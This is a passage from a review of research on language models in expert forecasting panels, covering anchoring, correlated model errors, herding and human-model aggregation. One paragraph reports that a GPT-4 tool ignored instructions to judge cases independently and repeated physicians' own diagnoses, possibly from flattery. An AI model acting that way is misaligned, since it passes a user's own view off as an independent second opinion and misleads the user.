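It is unclear whether experts would respond to a number in the same way. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites several studies in which people discounted advice that was far from their first judgment, but also one in which clinicians moved toward an algorithm's estimate despite strongly disagreeing with it. If panelists resemble Kovach's participants, a model would most influence the experts with the most extreme views. These experts may be overconfident, or they may be the only ones who read the question correctly, like the simulated expert who gave up the right reading of the ransom question.

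### Estimating before seeing the model

Several findings support asking people for a private estimate before showing them the model's. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of customer reviews had more influence when people saw them before the reviews than after. People who read the reviews first often did not revise their opinion at all. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's. The odds of switching fell by about 42% with each extra point on a five-point confidence scale, after adjusting for whether the person and the AI were right. This analysis covered only 27 people, and the researchers thought of it after the experiment.

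Experts benefit from resisting advice only if it is worse than their own judgment. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 70 physicians saw the opinion of a customized GPT-4 either before or after working through difficult cases alone. Those who saw it first scored 85%, and those who first worked alone scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the model's opinion first did significantly better, by 8.9 points. The model alone scored at least as well as either group, so being swayed by it mostly helped. The trial had no planted errors, so it can't show which order is safer when the model is wrong.

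It did reveal an unexpected problem with consulting the model second. Physicians who had worked alone pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the model apparently did not follow its instructions to analyze the case independently before considering those answers. In a sample of cases, the model's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the model had not seen a physician's answers, its list included all three diagnoses that another physician had given for the same case only 3% of the time. Whether the cause is anchoring or flattery, an expert who consults the model this way may mistake a repetition of their own answers for a second opinion. This is another reason to keep the experts' answers out of the model's first prompt.

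Everyone on the panel should also see the model's answer at the same stage. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, analyze mathematically how an adviser should respond when a client may also consult a chatbot. An adviser who knows whether the client will consult it can fully allow for its influence. If the adviser doesn't know, no single recommendation suits both cases, and the remaining error is largest when the chance of consultation is somewhere in the middle. A facilitator shouldn't steer the experts' answers, but has the same difficulty interpreting them when only some experts have privately asked a chatbot.

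In a forecasting game with 69 people, Liu and Sinchaisri also found that participants who received two AI recommendations gave their own first estimate only about a third of the weight. A panelist who reads a model's number in the briefing and then asks a chatbot may likewise count the same opinion twice.

A private first estimate also lets the organizer calculate each expert's weight of advice afterwards. If the experts seem to have followed the model too closely, the organizer still has their original answers.

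### Reasons without a number

An organizer could instead withhold the model's estimate and show only its evidence and arguments. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on medical emergencies, reviews earlier experiments on this idea. In one experiment on nutrition decisions, people who saw AI explanations without a recommendation learned more than people who had no AI support. The results also indicated that they thought more carefully about the explanations than people who were also shown a recommendation, either before or after making their own first decision.

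People can learn about nutrition without making better estimates, and a fluent argument can persuade them as much as a number can. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites research in which long written explanations made people rely too much on AI, because they tended to believe plausible reasoning without checking it. Experts can also infer the model's approximate probability from a list of reasons why an attack is likely to succeed. Evidence on both sides, with sources that the experts can check, should be safer than a defense of the model's answer, but nobody seems to have compared the two on an expert panel.

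More explanation alone does not seem to help people tell right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied how much detail people saw about an AI's advice and whether it came with a written explanation. This changed how often people followed the advice but not how well they made that distinction. Overall, participants rejected the advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two thirds of those trials.

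### Ranges and a record of accuracy

Telling people how accurate a model is has little effect on how they revise their estimates. Kovach and colleagues told half of their participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and how often it correctly identified people over 21 and people under 21. These participants remembered the figures somewhat better than the others guessed them, but they revised their estimates in much the same way.

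Letting people learn from experience how much to trust a model looks more promising. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) concludes that feedback on the true answers is crucial for learning how much to rely on a language model. It also discusses older experiments in which people learned to recognize good advisers without feedback. In one, advisers gave a range with each estimate, and people may have taken a wide range as a sign that the adviser was unsure.

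A language model's range may not give that warning, even after an organizer has used seed questions to widen it.

The same seed questions could provide the feedback. Each expert would answer them privately, then see the model's answer and range, then the correct answer. This would show the experts where the model fails in their subject, which an overall accuracy figure can't do. The questions should include some that the model gets wrong, or the exercise could build the same misplaced trust as the ten correct mammograms. Nobody appears to have tried this on an expert panel, but it would add little work to a study that already uses seed questions.

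## Do models make a panel's judgments too alike?

Experts who all rely on the same model can weaken a panel, even if they have learned how far to trust it, because its mistakes turn up in everyone's answers. The problem is worse for panels of simulated experts. Language models share many of their errors, even when different companies built them, so asking one model many times adds almost nothing and mixing several models helps only modestly. Researchers know much less about human panels whose members consult a model. Judging by the arithmetic, every expert can become more accurate while the panel as a whole barely improves or even gets worse.

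### What correlated errors cost

Suppose a panel has n equally good members who tend to be neither too high nor too low. Their error correlation, r, is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If one member's squared error averages σ², the squared error of the panel's mean averages

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n.

With m independent members it would be σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent panelists the panel is worth:

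n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

Five panelists count as 5 ÷ 1.8, or about 2.8, independent ones when the correlation r is 0.2, and as 5 ÷ 4.08, or about 1.2, when r is 0.77. Each added member helps less, because the total can never exceed 1 ÷ r, which is 5 when r is 0.2 and about 1.3 when r is 0.77.

The formula leaves out shared bias, which averaging can't reduce at all.

### How alike the models' errors are

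The 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The models had no search tool and gave only a number. The correlation between their errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Leaving out questions whose answers were probably in the models' training data made almost no difference. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.18 independent ones. (The paper gives 1.3, which is the limit for any number of such models.) All three also overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

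But a correlation measured this way exaggerates how much the models' judgments have in common, because each error is the difference between a probability and an outcome of 0 or 1. Two forecasters who both correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads make identical errors on every toss. The paper compares its 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters from earlier research. That comparison is fair only if the earlier research measured errors in the same way on similar questions.

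Questions about quantities avoid this difficulty because their answers are fixed. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 small open models 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of things that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee the people at a conference drank. They measured errors in powers of ten. The errors in answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this shared bias explained only about a sixth of the persistent error. The rest could come from similar training data or from peculiarities of the questions, and the study can't separate the two.

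Different models also often choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company. Models therefore don't seem to be growing more independent as they improve, though all the models studied date from 2025 or earlier.

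When models make similar errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than one good model. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of the 15 models had the right answer. A majority vote got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The vote did worse because models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

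Unanimity is also much weaker evidence when advisers' errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they err independently, all 14 are wrong together about once in 20 million cases. At a correlation of 0.2 this happens about once in 2,000 cases, and at 0.5 about once in 66. A decision maker who sees 14 matching answers cannot tell from those answers alone how correlated the panel's errors are.

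Conventional models can also make similar errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found that averaging forecasts from conventional COVID-19 models gave a 34% improvement, compared with the 97% expected if their errors had been independent and unbiased.

### Asking one model again

The easiest way to build a panel is to run one model many times. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected about 350 answers to each question from each model, and the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. At that correlation, 30 answers are worth 1.10 independent answers. Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical error by a median of 1.7%, whereas 30 independent and unbiased answers would have reduced it by 74 to 79%.

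The answers to any one question did vary independently, but around the model's own wrong value, so averaging more of them only gives a more precise estimate of that wrong value. Raising the temperature spread the answers out without moving their center much, and in four models it changed the error of ten combined answers by about 1% at most. Personas seem to do little more, since the simulated panels changed more with the base model than with the persona.

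Resampling can help when a model's answers vary widely relative to its persistent error. On 15 questions about how many objects were in a container, averaging 30 answers reduced the error of one model, gpt-oss-20b, by 21.7%, but the median reduction across models was only 2.1%. All the models had 72 billion parameters or fewer and ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the figures for the best models of late 2026 could differ.

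### Choosing unlike models

Different base models give more variety than copies do, but a more varied panel isn't always a more accurate one. Suppose the better of two models has a typical error of a and the weaker one a typical error of b, neither is biased, and their errors have a correlation of r. A plain average of the two beats the better model only if

b² + 2rab < 3a².

At a correlation of 0.2, the weaker model's error can be up to about 54% larger than the better model's, and including it will still help when the two are weighted equally. At 0.77, the limit is about 13%. An organizer who knows the errors and the correlation can do better by choosing the weights. The best weight for the weaker model is positive as long as its error is less than the better model's error divided by the correlation, which allows it to be about 30% larger at a correlation of 0.77. Beyond that point the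 best weight is negative, meaning that the weaker model's estimate is useful only for correcting the better one's.

This helps to explain why studies of model crowds seem to disagree about the value of variety. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 4,928 mixtures of models that differed widely in accuracy. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of a single model, but no mixture significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model. Among five-model mixtures, the members' average accuracy predicted the team's accuracy almost perfectly, while the correlation between their errors barely predicted it.

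*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared five stronger models whose scores were close together, so variety mattered more. It used 113 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and a scale on which always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The best combination of five forecasts had two from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but removing it and choosing the best remaining combination lowered the score by about 1.7 points, because its forecasts were less like the others'. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points.

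The researchers, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, conclude that the best team never takes all its forecasts from one model, but their rules guaranteed this by allowing at most three of the five forecasts to come from any model. Their tests of continuous mixtures are better evidence, because they had no such limit and also favored combining models. The researchers chose and scored the best team on the same questions and gave no confidence intervals, so the ranking could change on new questions.

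Douven's *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) makes a bolder case for weak but dissimilar models. Fifteen models without search estimated the chances of 254 events, and a statistical procedure set each model's weight using questions that had resolved earlier. The size of a model's weight correlated with the independence of its errors (rank correlation 0.48) but hardly with its accuracy (−0.08). Nine of the 15 models had negative weights.

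On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, a plain average of the models' estimates had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The learned weights lowered the score to 0.241, only slightly better than 0.25. A much simpler formula, based only on the difference between Gemini Pro's and Claude Haiku's estimates, scored 0.243. That formula cannot produce a probability below 27% or above 73%, so much of its advantage over the plain average may come from avoiding extreme forecasts.

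Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used far more data. They formed 1,121 pairs from 70 models with ForecastBench forecasts and compared each pair with a stronger model that had answered the same questions. When each pair's forecasts were combined with learned weights, 28% of the pairs matched or beat the stronger model, compared with only 6% when the forecasts were simply averaged. With learned weights, 65% came within 5% of the stronger model's Brier score or did better. Teams of three models gained most of the benefit of larger teams. Parts of the same question could fall into both the training and the test data, which may make the learned weights look better than they are.

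Few expert panels could learn such weights, because Douven's procedure learned from 160 earlier questions and a panel may have only 20 seed questions. With 20 questions, a measured error correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.77. A panel can use its seed questions to identify a bad model, but it would need more of them to identify one whose errors are usefully different.

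A small mixed panel is a reasonable compromise. *Diverse by Reasoning* (Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues, 2026) sorted 25 models into three groups by the similarity of their written reasoning and took the most typical model from each. By majority vote, the three models got 81 of 100 forecasting questions right, against 80 for all 25, and they also did slightly better on a second test. These differences are negligible, but the three models cost about a fifth as much as all 25. About one in six random trios did at least as well on each test. Choosing the most dissimilar models within each group did not help, and in one version a team of 12 such models did worse on both tests than all 25. This fits the failure of the 274-bot team against Metaculus's Pros, where adding weaker forecasters also reduced accuracy.

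Using models from different companies does not guarantee variety. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared models from 20 providers and found that they differed only within a narrow range. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. An organizer would do better to choose two or three models with good records and check that their errors on the seed questions are not nearly identical.

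### Different evidence and debate

Giving copies of one model different documents to read can also make them less alike. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, ran three copies of GPT-5.4 mini on 250 questions from Polymarket and 231 from FutureX. In their method, all three copies read the half of the documents most relevant to the question, and the researchers divided the rest among them. The copies then exchanged their reasons and cited documents, but not their probabilities, and forecast again.

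For comparison, the researchers gave every copy all the documents and let the copies see each other's probabilities. After one round of discussion, disagreement fell by about three quarters and the copies' errors became almost perfectly correlated. The table gives Brier scores. Its last row shows the score of a forecaster who always states the overall share of questions that resolved "yes", a figure nobody could have known in advance.

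| Arrangement | Polymarket | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Same documents, copies see probabilities | 0.182 | 0.243 |
| Same documents, copies see only reasons | 0.165 | 0.243 |
| Different documents, copies see only reasons | 0.165 | 0.221 |
| Always the overall "yes" rate | 0.178 | 0.229 |

Giving panel members different documents clearly helped on FutureX. On Polymarket, hiding the probabilities was enough, and dividing the documents added no measurable benefit. Hiding numbers between rounds takes an automated panel no extra work, so it is worth doing in any case.

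Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested whether debate works better among different models than among copies of one model. Groups of three models forecast 202 Metaculus questions, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. The researchers scored each group's median forecast by log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked together with the same information, debate reduced the loss from 0.501 to 0.481 (about 4%, p = 0.017). Among three copies of one model, the loss rose from 0.525 to 0.545, a change that could be due to chance.

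The p-value is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers ran four such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. The mixed groups were also already ahead by 0.024 before debating, slightly more than they gained from the debate. Giving each model different background information had no clear extra benefit. This doesn't contradict the FutureX result, because the background information in this study didn't significantly improve even the first forecasts, so the models had little useful information to exchange.

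Debate among copies of a model mostly produces agreement. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, three rounds of debate reduced disagreement within five-member teams by 93% but left the persistent error unchanged. Averaging and debate together reduced one model's error by 2.1%, at fifteen times the cost. In a second run, models that revised their answers without seeing the other models' answers improved at least as much.

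Models can also follow a crowd when they see only a tally. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had thousands of copies of a model, one after another, choose and recommend songs based on their titles and lyrics. Some copies could see how many recommendations each song had already received. Seeing this tally shifted the recommendations of all 13 models tested. On average, the models' choices shifted about nine times as far as people's had in an earlier experiment with download counts, or four times as far when the list was also sorted by popularity. Reasoning models followed the tally less, and GPT-5's choices shifted about as far as people's when the list was sorted.

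The people in the earlier experiment downloaded songs, whereas the models only read lyrics, and there is no correct answer to which song is best. The experiment with models is therefore a rough guide to how they would revise a risk estimate. Still, it adds a reason to keep other panelists' answers, or even a tally of them, out of a model's first prompt.

### Experts who consult the same model

Human panelists start with more variety than copies of a model, but a shared adviser can remove some of it. Suppose five experts estimate 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and each then privately gets an estimate of 60 from the same model. If they all move halfway, which is about the average weight people gave an algorithm's advice in earlier experiments, their estimates become 35, 40, 45, 50 and 55. The range falls from 40 to 20 and the mean rises from 30 to 45. The error of the mean falls from 30 to 15 if the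 true value is 60, but rises from 0 to 15 if the true value is 30. The range narrows by the same amount in both cases, so closer agreement doesn't show whether the panel has become more accurate.

On average, the effect depends on how independent the experts were initially. Suppose each expert and the model have a typical error of 10 points, and the model's errors are unrelated to the experts'. Each expert would then do best individually by moving halfway toward the model's estimate. If they all do so, the panel's squared error becomes a quarter of its original value plus a quarter of the model's squared error, and adding experts doesn't reduce the model's part. The table applies this to a panel of five.

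| Typical error, in points | Experts err independently | Experts' errors correlate at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One expert, before advice | 10 | 10 |
| One expert, after moving halfway | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Panel mean, before advice | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Panel mean, all consult one model | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Panel mean, each consults a different model | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Panel mean, model counted once as a sixth member | 4.1 | 5.3 |

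The row with different models assumes that the models' errors correlate at 0.6, close to the figure for the Fermi questions. If the experts' errors are independent, consulting the same model makes each expert more accurate but the panel less accurate. If their errors correlate at 0.2, the panel improves slightly, but by far less than its members do. In both cases, the panel does better if the experts consult different models or if the shared model's estimate is counted only once.

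It is unclear whether this happens on real panels. In the experiment with a careful and an overconfident forecasting assistant, signs of it appeared only in a comparison the researchers made after seeing the data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for it in the Metaculus crowd's forecasts on 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, comparing forecasts from just before that month with those from the following February. The forecasts had moved somewhat toward what language models later predicted (a correlation of 0.20). But they had also moved toward the true outcomes, as they should when news arrives, and after allowing for that, the remaining shift toward the models' predictions was not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

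This null result is weak evidence that the crowd was unaffected. If the true influence was as large as the estimate, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting it and would have needed about 500 questions to have a good chance. February 2023 was also only about two months after the launch. The study used predictions that newer models made in 2025 as a stand-in for any advice people had received. It had only the crowd's combined forecast, so it couldn't show whether individual forecasts had become more alike.

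The same paper raises the possibility that models and people share errors without any copying. Before ChatGPT, the crowd and the models tended to overestimate on the same kinds of questions (a correlation of 0.87), perhaps because the models had learned these errors from human writing. With only five categories of question, the match could be chance (p = 0.053). If it is real, the table above is too optimistic, because a model that makes the same mistakes as the experts corrects fewer of them.

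Advice can also make people's errors less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people who had help from a predictive AI during the task shared fewer errors than people without it. Majority voting raised accuracy from 67.8% to 70.5% without AI and from 75.5% to 82.6% with it. One plausible explanation is that the AI corrected mistakes that most people would otherwise have made. The AI was not a language model and was fairly accurate on these cases, so the result shows the effect of good advice. A model with its own consistent errors could make people's errors more alike.

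Another option is to show each expert several models' answers. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who saw predictions from three AIs became more accurate in most tasks, whether or not the AIs agreed. When five AIs split almost evenly, this seemed to leave people unsure and less able to benefit. If three models give a panel the same answer, the experts could become overconfident, since they may count it as three opinions when it is worth little more than one.

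Private first estimates help an organizer find out why experts' answers match. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper, notes that two people can give the same answer because one copied the other or because both made the same mistake independently. The organizer can't tell these cases apart from the final answers alone, but can with a record of each person's first judgment and when they saw the others'. That record wouldn't show whether the experts had consulted a chatbot beforehand, so the organizer should also ask which models they used and when.

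### Likeness in writing and ideas

Models also produce similar output. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. They also cite Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that one model's code was less varied than the code it was trained on. Changing the temperature or the prompt did not solve the problem.

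These studies examine what models produce by themselves, so they don't measure how much people's ideas converge when they work with a model. Similarity is also a drawback in a set of stories even if each is good, but it does no harm in a set of estimates if they are close to the truth. And two experts can describe a risk in nearly the same words but give it very different probabilities.

The findings apply more directly to the stages of an elicitation that depend on ideas, such as listing the ways an accident could happen or writing down reasons between rounds. If several experts draft their reasons with the same model, the panel may mistake one repeated argument for independent support from each expert. The panel may also never consider a scenario that the model doesn't suggest, and no method of averaging the estimates can correct that omission.

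## Does combining human and model judgments beat either alone?

An organizer can keep a model from influencing the experts by collecting its estimates separately and combining them with the panel's by formula. Whether the combined estimate beats the better of the two depends on how much their errors differ and how the organizer weights the two estimates. In a large study of event forecasts, adding weaker models to an existing forecast improved it by about 3%. Plain averages are riskier, and in one tournament no mixture of people and models beat the best model. People may also have less to add as models improve.

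### When a weaker source still helps

Suppose the panel and the model both make errors, but neither tends to be too high or too low. Let a be the spread (standard deviation) of the more accurate source's errors, b the spread of the other's, and r the correlation between them. The best weight for the less accurate source is

(a² − rab) ÷ (a² + b² − 2rab).

As with two models, the best weight for the less accurate source is positive whenever r is less than a ÷ b. With spreads of 0.20 and 0.25, that source helps as long as the correlation is below 0.8. A plain average gives it a weight of 0.5 whatever the spreads and correlation. The table compares the two weighting methods.

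| Error correlation | Best weight for the weaker source | Error with the best weight | Error of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.156 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.189 | 0.195 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.198 | 0.208 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.214 |

The stronger source alone has an error of 0.200, so a plain average is less accurate than that source once the correlation exceeds about 0.58. Between 0.58 and 0.8, the weaker source still contains useful information, but a plain average gives it too much weight. Bias adds further error. If a model's estimates are 10 points too high on average, a plain average with an unbiased panel will be 5 points too high.

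The organizer should compare the model with the panel's combined estimate, which is usually more accurate than any one expert's. In the earlier example of five independent experts, the mean had a typical error of about 4.5 points, against 10 for each expert. Adding a model as accurate as one of these experts helps only if the correlation between its errors and the mean's is below 0.45. Even if the correlation is zero, the model should get only a sixth of the weight.

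### The venture tournament

The clearest negative result comes from *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026). The study used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so nobody knew the outcomes. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders and picked the one it expected to raise more, which gave a complete ranking from 870 comparisons. The researchers gave the same task and information to 346 managers recruited online, and three investors with MBAs ranked all the projects under supervision.

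In the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, people's rankings of the ventures had correlations of 0.04 to 0.45 with the final amounts raised. Several models exceeded 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74 and put about 79% of pairs of ventures in the right order. Neither crowds nor teams of people and models did better than Gemini alone. The paper reports that adding human judgments lowered accuracy, an "augmentation trap" it attributes to noise in those judgments.

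This result is expected when one source is much better than the other. Suppose two rankings have correlations of 0.74 and 0.45 with the outcome. Averaging them with equal weights improves on the better one only if their correlation with each other is below about 0.29. With the best weights, the limit is about 0.61. The tournament is therefore good evidence against giving a much weaker judge equal weight, but weaker evidence that the managers' judgments contained no useful information missing from the model's.

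The best model was also a high standard to compare against, because nobody could have known beforehand which model would do best. With only 30 projects, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.87, so a small difference between Gemini and a mixed team could be due to chance. The managers had no special knowledge of the projects, whereas a panel's organizers choose experts for what they know about the subject.

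### Hybrid crowds judging headlines

Abels and Lenaerts (2025) show in *Wisdom from Diversity* how much the weights matter. People and 18 language models, none newer than early 2025, judged whether news headlines were genuine or had been altered by swapping one group for another, such as changing "men" to "women". The average person was right 55% of the time, and every model did better. But the models tended to be wrong about the same headlines. On a scale where 0 means two judges' mistakes are unrelated and 1 means the greatest overlap, pairs of models averaged 0.86 and pairs of people 0.39.

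The researchers then formed groups of eight and combined their answers in several ways. The most elaborate method learned separate weights for headlines about age, ethnicity and gender, and the researchers tested it on headlines it had not learned from.

| Group of eight | Plain average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| Randomly chosen models | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| People and randomly chosen models | 64.1% | 77.7% |
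| Models with the best general test scores | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| People and those models | 67.8% | 81.3% |

With a plain average, adding people to randomly chosen models slightly lowered accuracy, while adding them to the best models raised it. With learned weights, the mixed groups beat both people and models. Also with these weights, groups of people beat groups of randomly chosen models, although the models were better individually. This was presumably because the people's mistakes were more varied, which made the weighting more effective.

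Judging headlines is a different task from forecasting. This method, like the learned weights for crowds of models, also needs far more past answers than a panel's seed questions usually provide.

### Forecasting whether studies replicate

Researchers' predictions about whether a published finding will hold up when someone repeats the study are closer to expert judgment. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, had 97 researchers trade in prediction markets on 30 such studies in April 2023. In the hybrid markets, they traded alongside software agents trained on 402 earlier replications. The agents were not language models. People could see the market price as they traded, so the hybrid markets did not combine separate human and agent estimates.

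In three fields, the researchers also ran markets with only people. The table gives the average distance between the final price and the outcome (0 or 1), so a market that always stayed at 0.50 would score 0.50.

| Field | Agents only | People only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.452 | 0.414 | 0.411 |
| Sociology | 0.472 | 0.536 | 0.424 |
| Psychology | 0.528 | 0.378 | 0.523 |

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that hybrid markets generally matched or beat the alternatives. But across these 15 studies, the average error was 0.443 for people alone and 0.453 for the hybrid markets, so adding agents did not improve accuracy overall. In economics, the hybrid market had a marginally smaller error, but it predicted only three of the five outcomes correctly, while people alone predicted four. The hybrid market's advantage in sociology comes almost entirely from one study, for which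 the paper lists a human-only price of 0.23 but records the prediction as "replicated". If the price was really 0.77, the two markets performed almost equally well in sociology.

The agents provided little information about individual studies. In their own markets, prices for all 30 studies fell between 0.61 and 0.76, although only 17 replicated. Forecasts that vary so little can correct a panel's general optimism or pessimism, but they can't help it identify which findings to doubt.

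### Weighting by confidence

An organizer could give more weight on each question to the human or the model, whichever is more confident, instead of using fixed weights. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 171 neuroscience experts and three versions of Llama 2, now a very old model. Each question showed two versions of the summary of a neuroscience study, one with altered results, and asked which was genuine. Each expert answered three of the 100 questions and rated their confidence. Each model's answer was the version whose wording was more predictable to it, and its confidence was the difference in predictability between the two.

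Yáñez and colleagues turned each answer into a signed number, positive for the first version and negative for the second, whose size was the confidence. They combined the numbers as

evidence = β₀ + β₁ × expert + β₂ × model,

and converted the evidence to a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−evidence)). They estimated the β values from the other 99 questions. A member whose confidence is a good guide to accuracy gets a large β, so a very confident expert can outweigh a model that barely prefers the other version.

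The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, yet adding an expert improved all seven possible teams of one, two or three models. Yáñez and colleagues chose models and questions for which this gap was small, because people might have nothing to add to a much more accurate model. They compared their method only with a slower one that also used confidence, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the confidence ratings.

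The method depends on a measure of confidence that tracks accuracy, and a model's stated confidence may not. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) tried to predict when a model's forecast would beat an existing one. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models' stated confidence scored between 0.46 and 0.50, while their past performance relative to the existing forecast scored 0.68. A panel would do better to weight a model by its record than by its stated confidence.

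### Adding a model to an existing forecast

Tiwari and colleagues' main question was whether a model adds information to a forecast that someone already has from a market, a crowd or a statistical method. If the existing forecast is g, the model's is f and the outcome is y, the best weight for the model is

average of (f − g)(y − g) ÷ average of (f − g)².

Adding a model's forecast to a market's helps if outcomes tend to lie on the model's side when the two differ. If the market's forecast for an interest rate cut is 70%, the model's is 55% and the best weight for the model is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%. The size of the disagreement doesn't matter by itself, since a model's forecasts can be far from the market's and still have a best weight of zero.

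They tested this on 4,974 yes-or-no questions with four open models, the largest being gpt-oss-120b. The models had no search tool and did not see the existing forecast. For each question, the researchers learned the weights only from questions that had already resolved. They fitted one set of weights to all the questions and another to each source, such as a particular market, and relied more on a source's own weights as its record grew.

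The existing market or crowd forecasts had a Brier score of 0.0757 after recalibration. The best model scored 0.0946, about 25% worse, but combining the two gave a score of 0.0732, which is 3.35% better than the existing forecasts alone (95% interval 1.80 to 4.90%).

The gain varied widely by source. On the crowd forecasting platform INFER, the Brier score fell from 0.0716 to 0.0668, but on Polymarket it fell only from 0.0601 to 0.0597, which could be chance. The models together received an average weight of 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the fewest participants and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. Large crowds' forecasts may already reflect most of the information a model could add, though the study can't establish that crowd size caused the difference in weight.

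This is moderately encouraging for expert panels, which are much smaller than these crowds. Douven points out that a market keeps updating as people trade on new information, whereas a panel gives its judgments at one time, so a model that falls far short of a market may still be competitive with a panel. But experts are also chosen for their knowledge, and Tiwari and colleagues tested no expert panels or questions about quantities.

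A later test on 1,173 questions found a gain of similar size, 0.0023 points, but the interval (−0.0004 to 0.0049) includes zero, so the test doesn't independently confirm the result. Stronger models with search might add more than these four did, or they might mostly find information the crowd has already read.

The procedure also needs more data than a panel normally has. It does not change the existing forecast until 150 questions have resolved. After that, a source with 20 resolved questions gets 29% of its weights from its own record and the rest from the record of all sources. A panel could borrow weights in the same way from earlier panels on similar subjects, if organizers kept the model's estimates alongside the experts' and scored both.

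### Keeping the estimates separate

Models could add less to an existing forecast when they saw it before giving their own. In Tiwari and colleagues' study, the potential improvement in Brier score fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072. An early test in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) also favored independent forecasts. GPT-4 and Claude 2 became more accurate after seeing the human crowd's median, but simply averaging their original forecasts with the human ones was more accurate still. That test was small, and leakage may have affected its results.

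The explanation is probably the same in both cases. A model that has seen the panel's answer moves toward it, so the organizer counts part of the panel's opinion twice when combining the two. People also tend to move toward a model's answer when they see it before giving their own.

Older research is more pessimistic. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues for the finding that people who decide with an AI's help routinely fail to benefit from the useful information in its predictions. The meta-analysis is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the current models. It also concerns a different problem, since a person who sees an AI's prediction has to work out case by case when to trust it, whereas a formula applied to separate estimates only needs weights that are right on average.

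### When the model's quality is unknown

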